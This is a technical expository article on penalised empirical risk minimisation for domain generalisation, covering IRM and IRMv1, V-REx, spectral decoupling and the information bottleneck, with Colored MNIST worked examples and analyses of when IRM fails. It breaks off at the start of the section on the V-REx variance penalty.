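# Penalised empirical risk minimisation for domain generalisation: IRM, V-REx, spectral decoupling and the information bottleneck

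## Training on several domains and adding a penalty to the average error

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it also works on a source that was not in the training data. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (Sener and Koltun, 2023) gives examples of such sources, including hospitals that produce medical scans, types of camera, and the periods from which a collection of texts comes. The learner gets no data from the new source, labelled or unlabelled, whereas in domain adaptation it has unlabelled examples from that source during training (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020).

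Many domain generalisation methods minimise the average error on the training domains plus a weighted penalty, and they differ in what the penalty measures. Four widely used ones are invariant risk minimisation (IRM), variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), spectral decoupling (SD) and IB-ERM, which adds an information bottleneck penalty to plain training.

The usual example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which showed that recognition systems found and labelled cows correctly in alpine pastures but missed or mislabelled them on beaches. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a thought experiment by adding camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can therefore remove most of its training error by sorting green landscapes from beige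 ones, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow standing on sand.

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed keeping training data from different sources separate, because nothing in a single set of photographs shows that the background is the wrong thing to look at. Suppose that cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the cow pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. The link between cows and green is strong in both sets but differs in strength, while the link between cows and their shape is the same in both. Shuffling the two sets together destroys this evidence, yet shuffling is common practice. The people who made MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, deliberately gave the training and test sets similar mixes of writers.

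### Domains, risks and features

Each source or condition of data collection is a *domain*; many papers write "environment". Domain e has its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. A predictor f turns an input into a prediction, and a loss function ℓ scores that prediction against the label. The *risk* of f on domain e is its expected loss there:

R_e(f) = E_e[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ]

*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) minimises the average loss over the training examples from all the domains, with no added term. When every domain has the same number of examples, this is equivalent to minimising the sum of the domains' estimated risks.

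The goal of domain generalisation is more demanding than a low average. Most papers state it as a worst case over a set E_all, which holds the training domains and all the unseen ones:

minimise over f the value of max_e R_e(f), for e in E_all

The goal cannot be met without some limit on E_all. As Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) explain in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, for any two-class classifier a method returns, there could be a domain where every label is the opposite of what the classifier predicts. The theory therefore needs an assumption about what stays the same across domains. The common one, stated in *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), is that some subset of the features has the same relation to the label in every domain.

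Those features, such as the animal's shape, are *stable* (the literature mostly calls them "invariant"). A *spurious* feature, such as the pasture, also predicts the label in the training domains, but its relation to the label can change elsewhere. Given the assumption, the predictor that solves the worst-case problem relies on the stable features. In practice, it is hard to tell the two kinds apart using only a handful of training domains.

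A neural network first computes a set of features from the input x, called the *representation* Φ(x). Its last layer, the *classifier* w, turns these features into a prediction, so that f(x) = w(Φ(x)). Papers call this layer a classifier even when the label is a number. When the task is classification, w outputs *logits*, which are scores that another function converts into probabilities. Of the four penalties, the information bottleneck penalty acts on Φ(x), spectral decoupling on the logits, V-REx on the risks themselves, and IRM on how each risk responds to a change in w.

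*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger et al., 2020) distinguishes two ways in which domains can differ. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays fixed. Under *concept shift*, that relation changes. The cow photographs are a case of covariate shift, at least if people label them by looking at the animal, because a given picture then gets the label "cow" in any country, and countries differ only in how often such pictures turn up. The background is still spurious, because on its own it predicts the label better in one country than in another.

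### Colored MNIST

The best-known test problem in the field is of the second kind. Arjovsky and colleagues made it from MNIST by a short procedure:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
3. Copy the final label and flip the copy with a probability that depends on the domain: 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second, 0.9 in the test domain.
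4. Colour the image red if the copy is 1 and green if it is 0.

Colour therefore agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test domain. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain because of the noise in step 2, so a model that ignores colour can be right on at most 75% of images, even if it reads every digit perfectly.

A rule that uses only colour is right on 85% of the pooled training data. When shape and colour point to different labels, colour is right nearly twice as often (0.85 × 0.25 against 0.15 × 0.75), so the rule with the highest training accuracy follows colour and ignores shape. In the test domain, that rule is right on only 10% of images, much worse than random guessing. The shift is a concept shift because the same red 7 has a different probability of having the label 1 in each domain.

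Gagnon-Audet and colleagues adapted the design to time series. Each signal in their Spurious-Fourier data has a low-frequency component, which corresponds to colour, and a high-frequency component, which corresponds to shape. The low-frequency component agrees with the label in 80%, 90% and 10% of cases in the three domains, while the high-frequency component agrees with it in 75% of cases in every domain.

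### The common form

The shared recipe, in symbols, is

minimise over f: Σ_e R_e(f) + λ·P(f)

where the sum runs over the training domains, P(f) is the penalty and λ ≥ 0 is the *penalty weight*. Setting λ to zero gives back ERM. Papers use other letters for the weight, and some average where others sum. Such differences are cosmetic: *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026), which analyses the IRM and V-REx penalties side by side, notes that summing the IRM penalty instead of averaging it merely rescales λ.

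WOODS offers the plainest statement of the form. It is a benchmark of ten time-series datasets, among them sleep recordings from different machines and sign-language videos from different signers. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues wanted to run methods on it that other researchers had designed for images, and so they had to rewrite those methods in one notation. Apart from two, GroupDRO and Transfer, every method they adapted came out as a risk term plus a penalty P(f). GroupDRO, for instance, has no penalty because it changes how much each domain counts in the average. Their definitions of the four penalties, for m training domains, are these:

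| Method | Penalty P(f) | What it measures | Does it compare domains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM (practical form, IRMv1) | (1/m) Σ_e ‖∇_w R_e(w·f)‖², taken at w = 1 | How far one fixed classifier is from being the best one in each domain | Yes, by holding every domain to the same classifier |
| V-REx | Variance of R_e(f) across domains | How unequal the risks are | Yes, directly |
| SD | Average of ‖f(x)‖² over the data | How large the logits are | No |
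| IB-ERM | (1/m) Σ_e Var(Φ(x)) within domain e | How widely the representation spreads | No |

In the IRM row, w is a single number that multiplies the output of f. The gradient is zero when no small rescaling of the output would lower that domain's risk.

As the last column shows, the penalties differ in how much they depend on domain labels. With a single training domain, the V-REx penalty is always zero, and the IRM penalty can test its classifier in only one domain. Spectral decoupling needs no domain labels. The bottleneck penalty hardly needs them either. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues compute the variance inside each domain and then average, while Ahuja and colleagues, who introduced the method, compute one variance over the pooled data. Penalties can also be combined. Ahuja and colleagues' objective, IB-IRM, includes both the IRM term and the variance term, each with its own weight.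 Dropping the IRM term leaves IB-ERM.

Sener and Koltun write the objective more generally, as the empirical risk plus an unspecified term called "Penalty", which includes the weight. They did not need to specify the penalty because they were studying how to optimise such objectives. They suspect that minimising both terms jointly does harm, and they tried the same optimiser on three methods, including V-REx. Recent papers still use this form. *Moment Alignment* (2025) writes IRMv1 as the ERM loss plus λ times an average squared gradient. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which looks for directions inside language models that correspond to concepts, uses the same mean loss for its IRM and V-REx baselines and changes only the penalty.

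### Why a penalty might help

The simplest reason for the form is a piece of bookkeeping that Sener and Koltun spell out. For any predictor,

risk on an unseen domain = risk on the seen domains + (risk on the unseen domain − risk on the seen domains)

Training data give an estimate of the first term on the right but not of the bracket. The bracket involves a domain from which there are no data, so the penalty is used in its place.

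Colored MNIST shows what is at stake, if error rates serve as the risks:

| Rule | Error on seen domains | Gap | Error on the unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 15% | 75 points | 90% |
| Follow shape | 25% | 0 points | 25% |

ERM uses only the first column of figures, where the colour rule is ten points better. A useful penalty has to be larger for the colour rule than for the shape rule, and its weight λ has to be large enough to outweigh that advantage. The colour rule has errors of 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training domains, so its V-REx penalty, the variance of those errors, is 0.0025. The shape rule has an error of 0.25 in both, so its penalty is zero. Adding the weighted penalty to the summed errors gives 0.30 + 0.0025λ for colour and 0.50 for shape, so the shape rule has the lower objective once λ exceeds 80. At any smaller weight, the penalty still favours the shape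 rule but doesn't change which rule is chosen.

This identity holds for every predictor and every domain, so it does not favour any particular penalty. The case for a penalty depends on the further claim that P(f) is large when the gap is large, and each method needs its own argument for that claim. Krueger and colleagues, for example, assume that the variation among the training domains is representative of the variation to come, though the later shifts may be more extreme. In some settings the link can be made formal. With the features held fixed, *Moment Alignment* relates the size of the IRMv1 gradients to an upper bound on the error in the target domain. But such a bound depends on assumptions about how the new domain relates to the old ones, and these cannot be checked using the training data.

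### How this differs from weight decay

Adding a penalty to a loss is an old technique in statistics. The most common example in neural networks is weight decay, which adds the squared size of the parameters, (λ/2)‖θ‖². It is meant to reduce the gap between the error on the training set and the error on new examples from the same distribution. A flexible model can memorise chance patterns in its training set, and keeping the weights small makes that harder. More data from the same distribution also closes this gap. But no amount of data from the two training domains of Colored MNIST closes the gap in the table above, because colour does predict the label in those domains.

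A preference for small weights can even lead a method to rely on a spurious feature. Arjovsky and colleagues construct a case in which the label is a million times its cause, and a second input, an effect of the label, is a million or ten million times the label, depending on the domain. Predicting from the cause takes a very large weight, while predicting from the effect takes a very small one. There are too few examples to rule out the effect, so a method that favours small weights uses it. They also point out that ordinary regularisation often builds in an invariance the designer already knows about, such as the fact that a shifted picture of a cow is still a picture of a cow, whereas IRM has to learn from the differences between domains which relations are stable.

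That contrast fits IRM and V-REx well but the other two methods less well. Spectral decoupling is closely related to weight decay. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) obtained it in *Gradient Starvation* by replacing the weight-decay term in a standard classification loss with the squared size of the logits. They were trying to explain why a network that has learned one strong feature stops learning the others, and their objective does not involve domains.

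## Invariant risk minimisation: penalising domains that disagree about the best classifier

In Colored MNIST, the best classifier that uses only shape is the same in both training domains, but the best classifier that uses only colour differs between them. IRM treats this difference as a sign that colour is a spurious feature.

### The two-level problem

Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation Φ on which one classifier w is the best possible classifier in every training domain at once. The combination w∘Φ, meaning w applied to the output of Φ, is then an *invariant predictor*. There may be many of these, and IRM selects the one with the lowest total risk:

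minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimises R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training domain e

The problem has two levels because checking the constraint means solving another minimisation inside each domain, and the answers change whenever Φ does.

For the usual losses the constraint has a simpler reading. Fix a feature value h and consider the best output for all inputs with Φ(x) = h. Under squared error it is the mean label among those inputs, E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h]. Under cross-entropy with two classes it is the log-odds of the label, which the same mean determines. So a single classifier can be optimal in every domain exactly when

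E_e[Y | Φ(X) = h] = E_e′[Y | Φ(X) = h]

for every pair of domains e and e′ and every value h that occurs in both. The condition places no restriction on feature values that occur in only one domain, and this gap turns out to be important.

On Colored MNIST, a representation that keeps colour fails the condition, whether or not it also keeps shape. A representation that keeps only shape passes. A constant representation also passes, because half the labels are 1 in each domain, but it doesn't help predict the label, which is why the objective still includes the risk.

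Causality links invariance to unseen domains. Suppose a system of equations generates the data by computing each variable from its direct causes plus noise. A new domain may alter these equations in any way that keeps the system free of loops, leaves the expected label given its direct causes unchanged, and keeps the noise in the label within bounds. Arjovsky and colleagues state that a predictor is invariant across all such domains if and only if it uses the direct causes of the label and nothing else.

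### From the constraint to IRMv1

Solving the inner problems exactly for each candidate Φ is impractical for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with a penalty D, which measures how far w is from optimal in domain e:

Σ_e [ R_e(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e) ]

To find a suitable D they begin with linear classifiers and squared error, where each domain's best classifier has a closed form:

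w_e = E_e[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ]⁻¹ E_e[Φ(X)Y]

The obvious penalty is the squared distance ‖w − w_e‖², but it has two problems. Suppose a representation contains a stable feature and a spurious feature multiplied by a number c. At c = 0, a classifier that uses only the stable feature is optimal in every domain, and the penalty is zero. At c = 0.001, each domain's best classifier w_e compensates by giving the spurious feature a weight a thousand times larger than at c = 1, so the distance is enormous. The penalty is therefore discontinuous at c = 0, the solution that training is supposed to reach. The second problem is that when c is large, w_e needs only a tiny weight on the spurious feature, so the penalty falls as that feature takes up more of the representation. Heavy regularisation of the inner regression did not fix either problem.

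The trouble comes from the matrix inverse. Multiplying through by E_e[ΦΦᵀ] removes it, and leaves the amount by which w violates the normal equations, the linear equations that any least-squares solution satisfies:

D_lin(w, Φ, e) = ‖ E_e[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ] w − E_e[Φ(X)Y] ‖²

This is a polynomial in w and Φ, so it has no jumps. It is zero exactly when w is optimal in domain e, and in the example with c it falls smoothly to its minimum at c = 0.

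Training could still drive the penalty towards zero without making the predictor any more invariant. Multiplying Φ by a small number γ and dividing w by γ leaves the predictions and risks unchanged but multiplies D_lin by γ². Fixing w in advance and training only Φ prevents this. The restriction loses no generality in principle, because Φ can absorb any rescaling or other invertible transformation that the classifier would have made.

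It remains to pick the fixed w, and a very simple one is enough. For linear predictors and convex losses, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a weight vector v splits into a representation and a classifier that is optimal in every domain if and only if v·∇R_e(v) = 0 in each of them. The plainest split, where Φ(x) is already the prediction and w is the number 1, leads to the same condition. Finally, they rewrite the violation of the normal equations as a derivative of the risk, which makes sense for other losses too. The outcome is IRMv1:

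minimise over Φ: Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ·‖∇_{w|w=1} R_e(w·Φ)‖² ]

With cross-entropy, Φ outputs logits, so w rescales the logits. If the network has several outputs, the same w multiplies them all.

### One number per domain

With squared error (and the conventional factor of ½), the derivative inside the penalty is

E_e[ (Φ(X) − Y)·Φ(X) ]

IRMv1's condition is weaker than the original IRM constraint, which requires the output to equal the mean label at every feature value. IRMv1 requires only that the errors, weighted by the output, average to zero in each domain. This gives one equation per domain, however rich the representation, so errors from outputs that are too high on some inputs can cancel errors from outputs that are too low on others. Every invariant predictor with its best classifier satisfies these equations, but so do some predictors that are not invariant.

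The predictor Φ(x) = 0 always makes the IRM penalty zero, even where the average label isn't zero. Arjovsky and colleagues knew this and relied on the risk term to exclude it. They left open whether other non-invariant predictors could have both low risk and a low penalty.

The zero predictor also affects training. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* expands the penalty for a model with two weights that multiply each other, the simplest stand-in for a two-layer network. The lowest-order term in the penalty is fourth order in the weights, while the risk has a second-order term. When the weights start small, the penalty is therefore nearly flat at first, and the risk term dominates early learning for any finite λ.

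Estimating the penalty from samples also takes some care. Write g for a domain's true derivative and ĝ for its estimate from a random batch of examples. Squaring the estimate gives, on average,

E[ĝ²] = g² + Var(ĝ)

so the result is positive even when g is zero, and minimising it rewards low noise as well as invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues instead draw two independent batches from the same domain and multiply their estimates. Independence gives E[ĝ₁ĝ₂] = g², with no noise term. The product can come out negative on a single step, and its own noise depends on the batch size.

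### The linear guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem for linear data to show that invariance across the training domains can carry over to new ones. They assume that the label is a linear function of hidden stable variables, plus noise that is independent of them. Hidden spurious variables may correlate with the stable variables and the noise in any way. The learner sees d inputs, which are a fixed linear mixture of the stable and spurious variables, and some linear map can recover the stable variables from these inputs.

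Let Φ be a linear representation of rank r, so it keeps r independent combinations of the d inputs. Suppose that there are more than d − r + d/r training domains and that they lie in "linear general position", which means roughly that each domain adds a constraint the others don't imply. Then a classifier that satisfies the normal equations on Φ in all the training domains is optimal on Φ in every domain. With 20 inputs, the theorem requires more than 12 domains at rank 10 and more than 39 at rank 1, so a representation that throws away less information needs fewer domains.

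The position condition is mild in one respect, since the collections of domains that violate it have measure zero. But the domains still have to differ in the right way. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so treating them as separate domains adds no information. Splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable does create differences, but it can also introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance that the method is meant to find.

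Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on synthetic regression data with ten inputs that cause the label and ten that are effects of it. They varied three things, which gave eight set-ups:

- whether a hidden variable influenced causes, label and effects
- whether a rotation scrambled the inputs
- whether the noise that changed between domains was in the label or in the effects

The experiment used three training domains, with noise settings of 0.2, 2 and 5, and the last also served to choose λ. It compared IRM with ERM and with invariant causal prediction, an older method that searches for a subset of inputs whose regression errors have the same distribution in every domain. Each method was judged by the error in its weights on the causes and by the size of its weights on the effects, which should be zero.

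IRMv1 was the most accurate on both measures in all eight set-ups, usually with errors orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction tended to reject most inputs, so it put little weight on the effects but got the weights on the causes badly wrong.

Three domains are far fewer than the dozen or more the theorem requires with 20 inputs, and Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic for this reason. They suspected that two domains are enough in many problems, because only the causal representation can make the conditional means match. They could not prove a counterpart of the theorem for nonlinear representations.

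### Too few domains

The theorem doesn't cover what happens when there are too few domains, or show that minimising the IRM objective produces a representation of the rank the theorem assumes. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) answered both questions for classification in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, using a model simple enough to solve.

Each example has a label y of +1 or −1, stable features drawn from a normal distribution centred on y·μ_c, and d_e spurious features drawn from one centred on y·μ_e, where μ_c is the same in every domain but μ_e varies. The learner sees a one-to-one function of all these features and has unlimited data from each of E domains.

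When that function is linear, the result depends on whether the number of domains, E, exceeds d_e. If it does, then apart from degenerate cases, any linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores all spurious features. If E is d_e or less and the means μ_e are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint exactly and has a lower risk than the best predictor built on stable features alone. IRM therefore selects a predictor that relies on spurious features, even with perfect optimisation.

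Spurious features can satisfy the invariance constraint when they are combined. Suppose there are two spurious features, each with variance 1, whose means are (1, 0) times the label in the first training domain and (0, 1) times the label in the second. Each feature's relationship to the label changes between domains, but their sum has mean 1 times the label and variance 2 in both, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both. In a third domain with means (−1, −1) times the label, the sum has the opposite sign to the label on average, and that classifier is usually wrong. With E domains, the d_e coefficients of the combination must satisfy E such equations, which gives the threshold.

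The damage can also be large. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that when the spurious features are informative enough, a predictor that uses only those features satisfies the constraint and makes fewer training errors than the best stable predictor. Colored MNIST, with one spurious feature and two training domains, has enough domains for its number of spurious features. A set of photographs from a handful of sources probably doesn't, because background, lighting, camera and framing can all vary.

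### A nearly invisible penalty

For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor with almost no penalty that nevertheless fails on new domains. The construction goes like this:

1. Draw a ball around the typical spurious features of each training domain, for each label, wide enough to contain nearly all of that domain's examples.
2. Inside the balls, let Φ output only the stable features.
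3. Outside them, let Φ output everything, spurious features included.
4. On top, use the classifier that ERM would choose.

On the training domains, this predictor is almost indistinguishable from the ideal one. In high dimensions, normally distributed points concentrate at a predictable distance from their centre, so the share of examples outside the balls shrinks exponentially with d_e. With 100 spurious features and balls whose squared radius is twice the typical squared distance, the bound on that share is e^(−12.5), or about four examples in a million. The gradient penalty is on the order of this share squared, times a factor that grows only linearly with d_e. On the few examples outside the balls, the predictor matches ERM's risk, which is lower than the ideal predictor's, so a finite penalty weight can favour it over the ideal predictor.

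If a new domain's means lie moderately far from all the training means, nearly all its examples fall outside the balls, where the predictor is the ERM solution. If the new domain also reverses the training correlations strongly enough, the error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small correction. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM needs training domains that roughly cover the space of possible domains, in which case ERM would also do well.

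This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that gradient descent on an ordinary network would find it. The network would have to learn a switch that almost no training example triggers. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction also depends on domains that barely overlap, because the representation can then memorise where each one lies. The IRM condition compares domains only at feature values they share, so it offers no protection in the regions between them.

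### A two-bit example that passes the wrong predictor

Kamath and colleagues found a failure that occurs even in low dimensions and persists with more domains. They reduced Colored MNIST to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁, the shape, is a copy of Y with the sign flipped with probability α in every domain. X₂, the colour, is a copy of Y with the sign flipped with probability β_e, which depends on the domain.

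With α = 0.25 and training values of 0.1 and 0.2 for β_e, as in the original Colored MNIST, the gradient condition leads to 0.5·X₁, the same predictor that full IRM selects. In a contrasting example, shape is the more reliable bit, with α = 0.1 and β_e equal to 0.2 and 0.25.

Consider predictors of the form w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ under squared error. Let a = 1 − 2α = 0.8 be the correlation of X₁ with Y, and b_e = 1 − 2β_e the correlation of X₂ with Y, which makes the correlation between the two bits a·b_e. The gradient condition in domain e is then

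w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂·a·b_e = w₁a + w₂b_e

Subtracting one domain's equation from the other's leaves 2w₁w₂a = w₂, so either w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625. If w₂ = 0, then w₁ is either 0, which gives the zero predictor, or a = 0.8, which gives 0.8·X₁, the predictor IRM selects. If w₁ = 0.625, substituting it back gives w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)), or about ±0.331.

So the predictor 0.625·X₁ + 0.331·X₂ has an IRMv1 penalty of exactly zero, although it uses colour. The errors behind that zero are easy to work out:

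| Flip rate of X₂ | Inputs | Share of data | Size of output | Size of true mean label | Contribution to gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | bits agree | 0.74 | 0.956 | 0.946 | +0.0069 |
| 0.20 | bits differ | 0.26 | 0.294 | 0.385 | −0.0069 |
| 0.25 | bits agree | 0.70 | 0.956 | 0.929 | +0.0182 |
| 0.25 | bits differ | 0.30 | 0.294 | 0.500 | −0.0182 |

The true means differ between the domains, so the predictor is not invariant in IRM's sense. Its output is too large when the bits agree and too small when they differ, and the two errors cancel in each domain.

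Among the four solutions, the risk term selects the one with the lowest training loss, and that is the one that uses colour. The resulting losses (half the squared error) are these:

| Domain | ERM | IRM | IRMv1, very large λ | Always predict 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, flip rate 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Training, flip rate 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Test, flip rate 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

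IRMv1 does worse than ERM on the test domain. It puts a weight of 0.331 on colour, compared with about 0.246 for ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues had left open whether there are non-invariant predictors that neither term of the objective removes, and this result shows that there are. The harm here is in the confidence of the predictions, though. All three trained predictors follow the sign of X₁, so they make the same yes-or-no decisions and have the same error rate.

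Adding more domains of the same kind doesn't help, because the gradient is linear in β_e, so a predictor that satisfies the condition in two domains satisfies it in all of them. The wrong solution also keeps the lowest loss as long as every training value of β_e is below 0.28. The extra solutions exist only when α is below about 0.146 or above 0.854, so the problem never appeared on the original Colored MNIST, where α = 0.25. With the logistic loss, the same happens when α is below 0.077.

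The failure was milder in real networks. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method on coloured digits, with random settings. On the original problem, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. With α = 0.1, the two losses were about equal, whereas the exact solution predicts that IRMv1 does worse. The failure became more visible when the network processed shape and colour in separate branches, which is closer to the two-bit model.

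Sampling noise causes another difficulty. In three domains with α = 0.25 and β_e of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the exact constraint gives the right predictor. If these probabilities change by at most 0.005, as they might in a finite sample, only the zero predictor satisfies the constraint. IRMv1 with a moderate λ still works despite the noise, but at a large enough λ its solution also drops abruptly to zero. So in practice, increasing λ towards infinity doesn't bring IRMv1 closer to IRM.

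Even the full IRM problem can select a poor predictor when more than one is invariant. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two invariant predictors, each built on a different input. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every domain. The second can have a loss slightly below 0.47 in all the training domains, so IRM selects it, but its loss can rise to 0.5 in other domains, which is no better than always predicting zero. Its loss can vary because IRM's constraint fixes the relation between feature and label but not how often each feature value occurs.

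### When IRM should beat plain training

IRM has no advantage over empirical risk minimisation (ERM) under some shifts. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many examples ERM and IRM need, using a version of IRM that minimises the risk among predictors whose penalty is at most a small tolerance ε.

Under covariate shift, where the relation of label to input is the same in every domain, the two methods converge on the same predictor, provided that every domain covers the whole range of inputs and the model class contains the correct predictor. They also need nearly the same number of examples. For a large class of models, the bounds on that number differ only by a constant.

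However, when a spurious input is an effect of the label, or a hidden cause influences both the input and the label, ERM converges to a predictor that uses the spurious input, and no amount of data corrects it. IRM gets within order √ε of the right predictor with a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². This guarantee covers linear and polynomial models. Its assumptions rule out two of the failures above by requiring diverse domains, whose number grows as n^p for n inputs and a polynomial of degree p, and by excluding predictors close to zero.

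Ahuja and colleagues then made three new versions of Colored MNIST, so that the colour became misleading for different reasons. They trained on between 1,000 and 60,000 images, with ten runs at each size:

| Why colour predicts the label | Type of shift | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The sampling favours certain pairs of colour and digit | Covariate shift | No clear winner |
| Colour depends on the noise that flips the label | Hidden common cause | IRM better: test error 0.45 against 0.7 |
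| Colour is a noisy copy of the label (the original) | Effect of the label | IRM better |
| A mixture of the previous two | Both | IRM better |

An error of 0.45 is barely better than guessing, so in the second row IRM avoids most of the damage but learns little that is useful.

The first row matters most in practice because human-labelled photographs, such as the cows and camels, are also a case of covariate shift, and ERM should do well on them with enough varied data. Arjovsky and colleagues use much the same observation in the dialogue that closes their paper to explain why ERM works so well on human-labelled data. They expect invariance to help more when the label does not come from the input, for example when the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result. However, the equivalence fails when data are scarce or domains cover different inputs, and both are common with photographs.

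### Repairs

The two-bit failure comes from replacing a condition on every feature value with a single average. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace it to the way IRM compares domains. IRM matches each domain to a common reference, the predictor's output, rather than matching domains to each other directly, so they agree only because they share that reference. In IRMv1 the reference becomes the average E_e[Φ(X)²] (for squared error), which varies between domains, so matching each domain to it no longer ensures that the domains agree.

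Their alternative, called MRI, exchanges the roles of label and output. It requires the mean output for a given label to be the same in every domain, and its practical form is

E_e[Φ(X)·Y] = E_e′[Φ(X)·Y]

In the two-bit example the left side is w₁a + w₂b_e. Since b_e differs between the domains, the equation holds only if w₂ is zero, and minimising the risk then gives 0.8·X₁, the predictor that full IRM selects. The constraint is linear in the weights, so for linear models the problem has a single minimum. Huh and Baidya prove that the constraint removes every spurious feature if there are more domains than spurious features and the domains differ enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that IRM needs the same number of domains, but they assumed normally distributed features, which Huh and Baidya's proof does not require.

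They also compared training runs on a small regression problem with one stable and one spurious feature. Whether IRMv1 reached the right solution depended on where the run started, and most runs missed it, while every run of MRI reached it. On image problems, MRI came close to the best achievable performance.

MRI assumes that the stable features have the same average for each label in every domain. If one hospital sees more severe cases of a disease than another, a predictor that uses only signs of the disease will have a higher average output for its patients with the disease, and the constraint will penalise the predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues had already raised this objection to methods that match the distribution of features given the label. IRM's condition allows such differences.

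A more direct fix would keep IRM's condition but test it against a richer family of classifiers than a single scalar. Arjovsky and colleagues suggested this, and Kamath and colleagues add that the test should tolerate small violations so that sampling noise doesn't rule out every useful predictor, but they had no practical algorithm for it.

Recent work still uses the scalar form. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classification, uses IRMv1 with w fixed at 1 and states the method's assumption that spurious correlations vary across the training domains while useful ones don't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a spurious feature can look invariant when the domains don't differ in the right ways, and that the representation may collapse to features that are invariant but uninformative. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reviews earlier language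 experiments and reports that IRM gained little over ERM on natural data. It also notes that the benefit of IRM depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the spurious correlation is.

Some people still defend the principle behind IRM without relying on the approximation. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) considers a language model trained on text that endlessly repeats that Berlin is the capital of France. Frequency alone would favour the false statement. The essay instead locates truth in what stays the same across separate channels of information, and presents IRM's original two-level problem as a formal version of that idea.

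Other methods keep the idea of invariance but change the penalty. In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng (2026) applies invariance to training language models to reason, and observes that most earlier methods were built for classifying images or tabular data. Cheng describes one of these, V-REx, as more stable in practice than IRM's gradient penalty.

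## Variance risk extrapolation: penalising unequal error across domains

The V-REx penalty depends only on the predictor's risk in each training domain. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues expect that if a predictor's risk differs between two training domains, it will probably differ more in a domain where the same shift is larger. If the risk is equal in all the training domains, there is no such trend to extrapolate.

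### From mixtures of domains to extrapolated ones

An older method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), prepares for new mixtures of the training domains. It minimises the worst value of

Σ_e λ_e·R_e(f), with every λ_e ≥ 0 and Σ_e λ_e = 1

Here λ_e is the share of domain e in the mixture, not a penalty weight. Risk is an average over examples, so the risk on an even mixture of two hospitals' scans is the average of the two hospitals' risks. The worst mixture is therefore the worst domain alone, and the objective reduces to max_e R_e(f). On Colored MNIST, this objective still favours the colour rule, whose worst training error is 0.2, over the shape rule, whose worst training error is 0.25.

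Minimax risk extrapolation (MM-REx) keeps the sum at 1 but lets each λ_e fall to a negative number λ_min. The worst case then gives the smallest allowed weight to every domain except the one with the highest risk, which gets all the rest:

(1 − m·λ_min)·max_e R_e(f) + λ_min·Σ_e R_e(f)

With risks of 0.2 and 0.4 and λ_min = −1, the weights are −1 and 2, so the objective is −1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.6. This exceeds the larger risk by 0.2, the same as the difference between the two risks.

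In Colored MNIST, the extrapolation can reach the real test domain. Colour disagrees with the label at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in the training domains and 0.9 in the test domain. Since 8 × 0.2 − 7 × 0.1 = 0.9, setting λ_min = −7 brings the test domain into the set. Much less extrapolation is needed to give the shape rule a lower objective than the colour rule. With error rates as risks, the colour rule's objective is 0.2 − 0.1·λ_min, which exceeds the shape rule's 0.25 once λ_min is below −0.5.

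Most extrapolated combinations don't correspond to a domain that could exist. If one kind of image makes up 40% of one domain and 10% of another, weighting the first domain by −1 and the second by 2 gives that kind of image a probability of −20%. The objective is still a well-defined combination of risks, but not a worst case over real distributions. As λ_min goes to minus infinity, the objective becomes infinite for any predictor with unequal risks, so only predictors with equal risk in every domain can minimise it.

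### The variance penalty

Variance risk extrapolation (V-REx) replaces the maximum with a variance:

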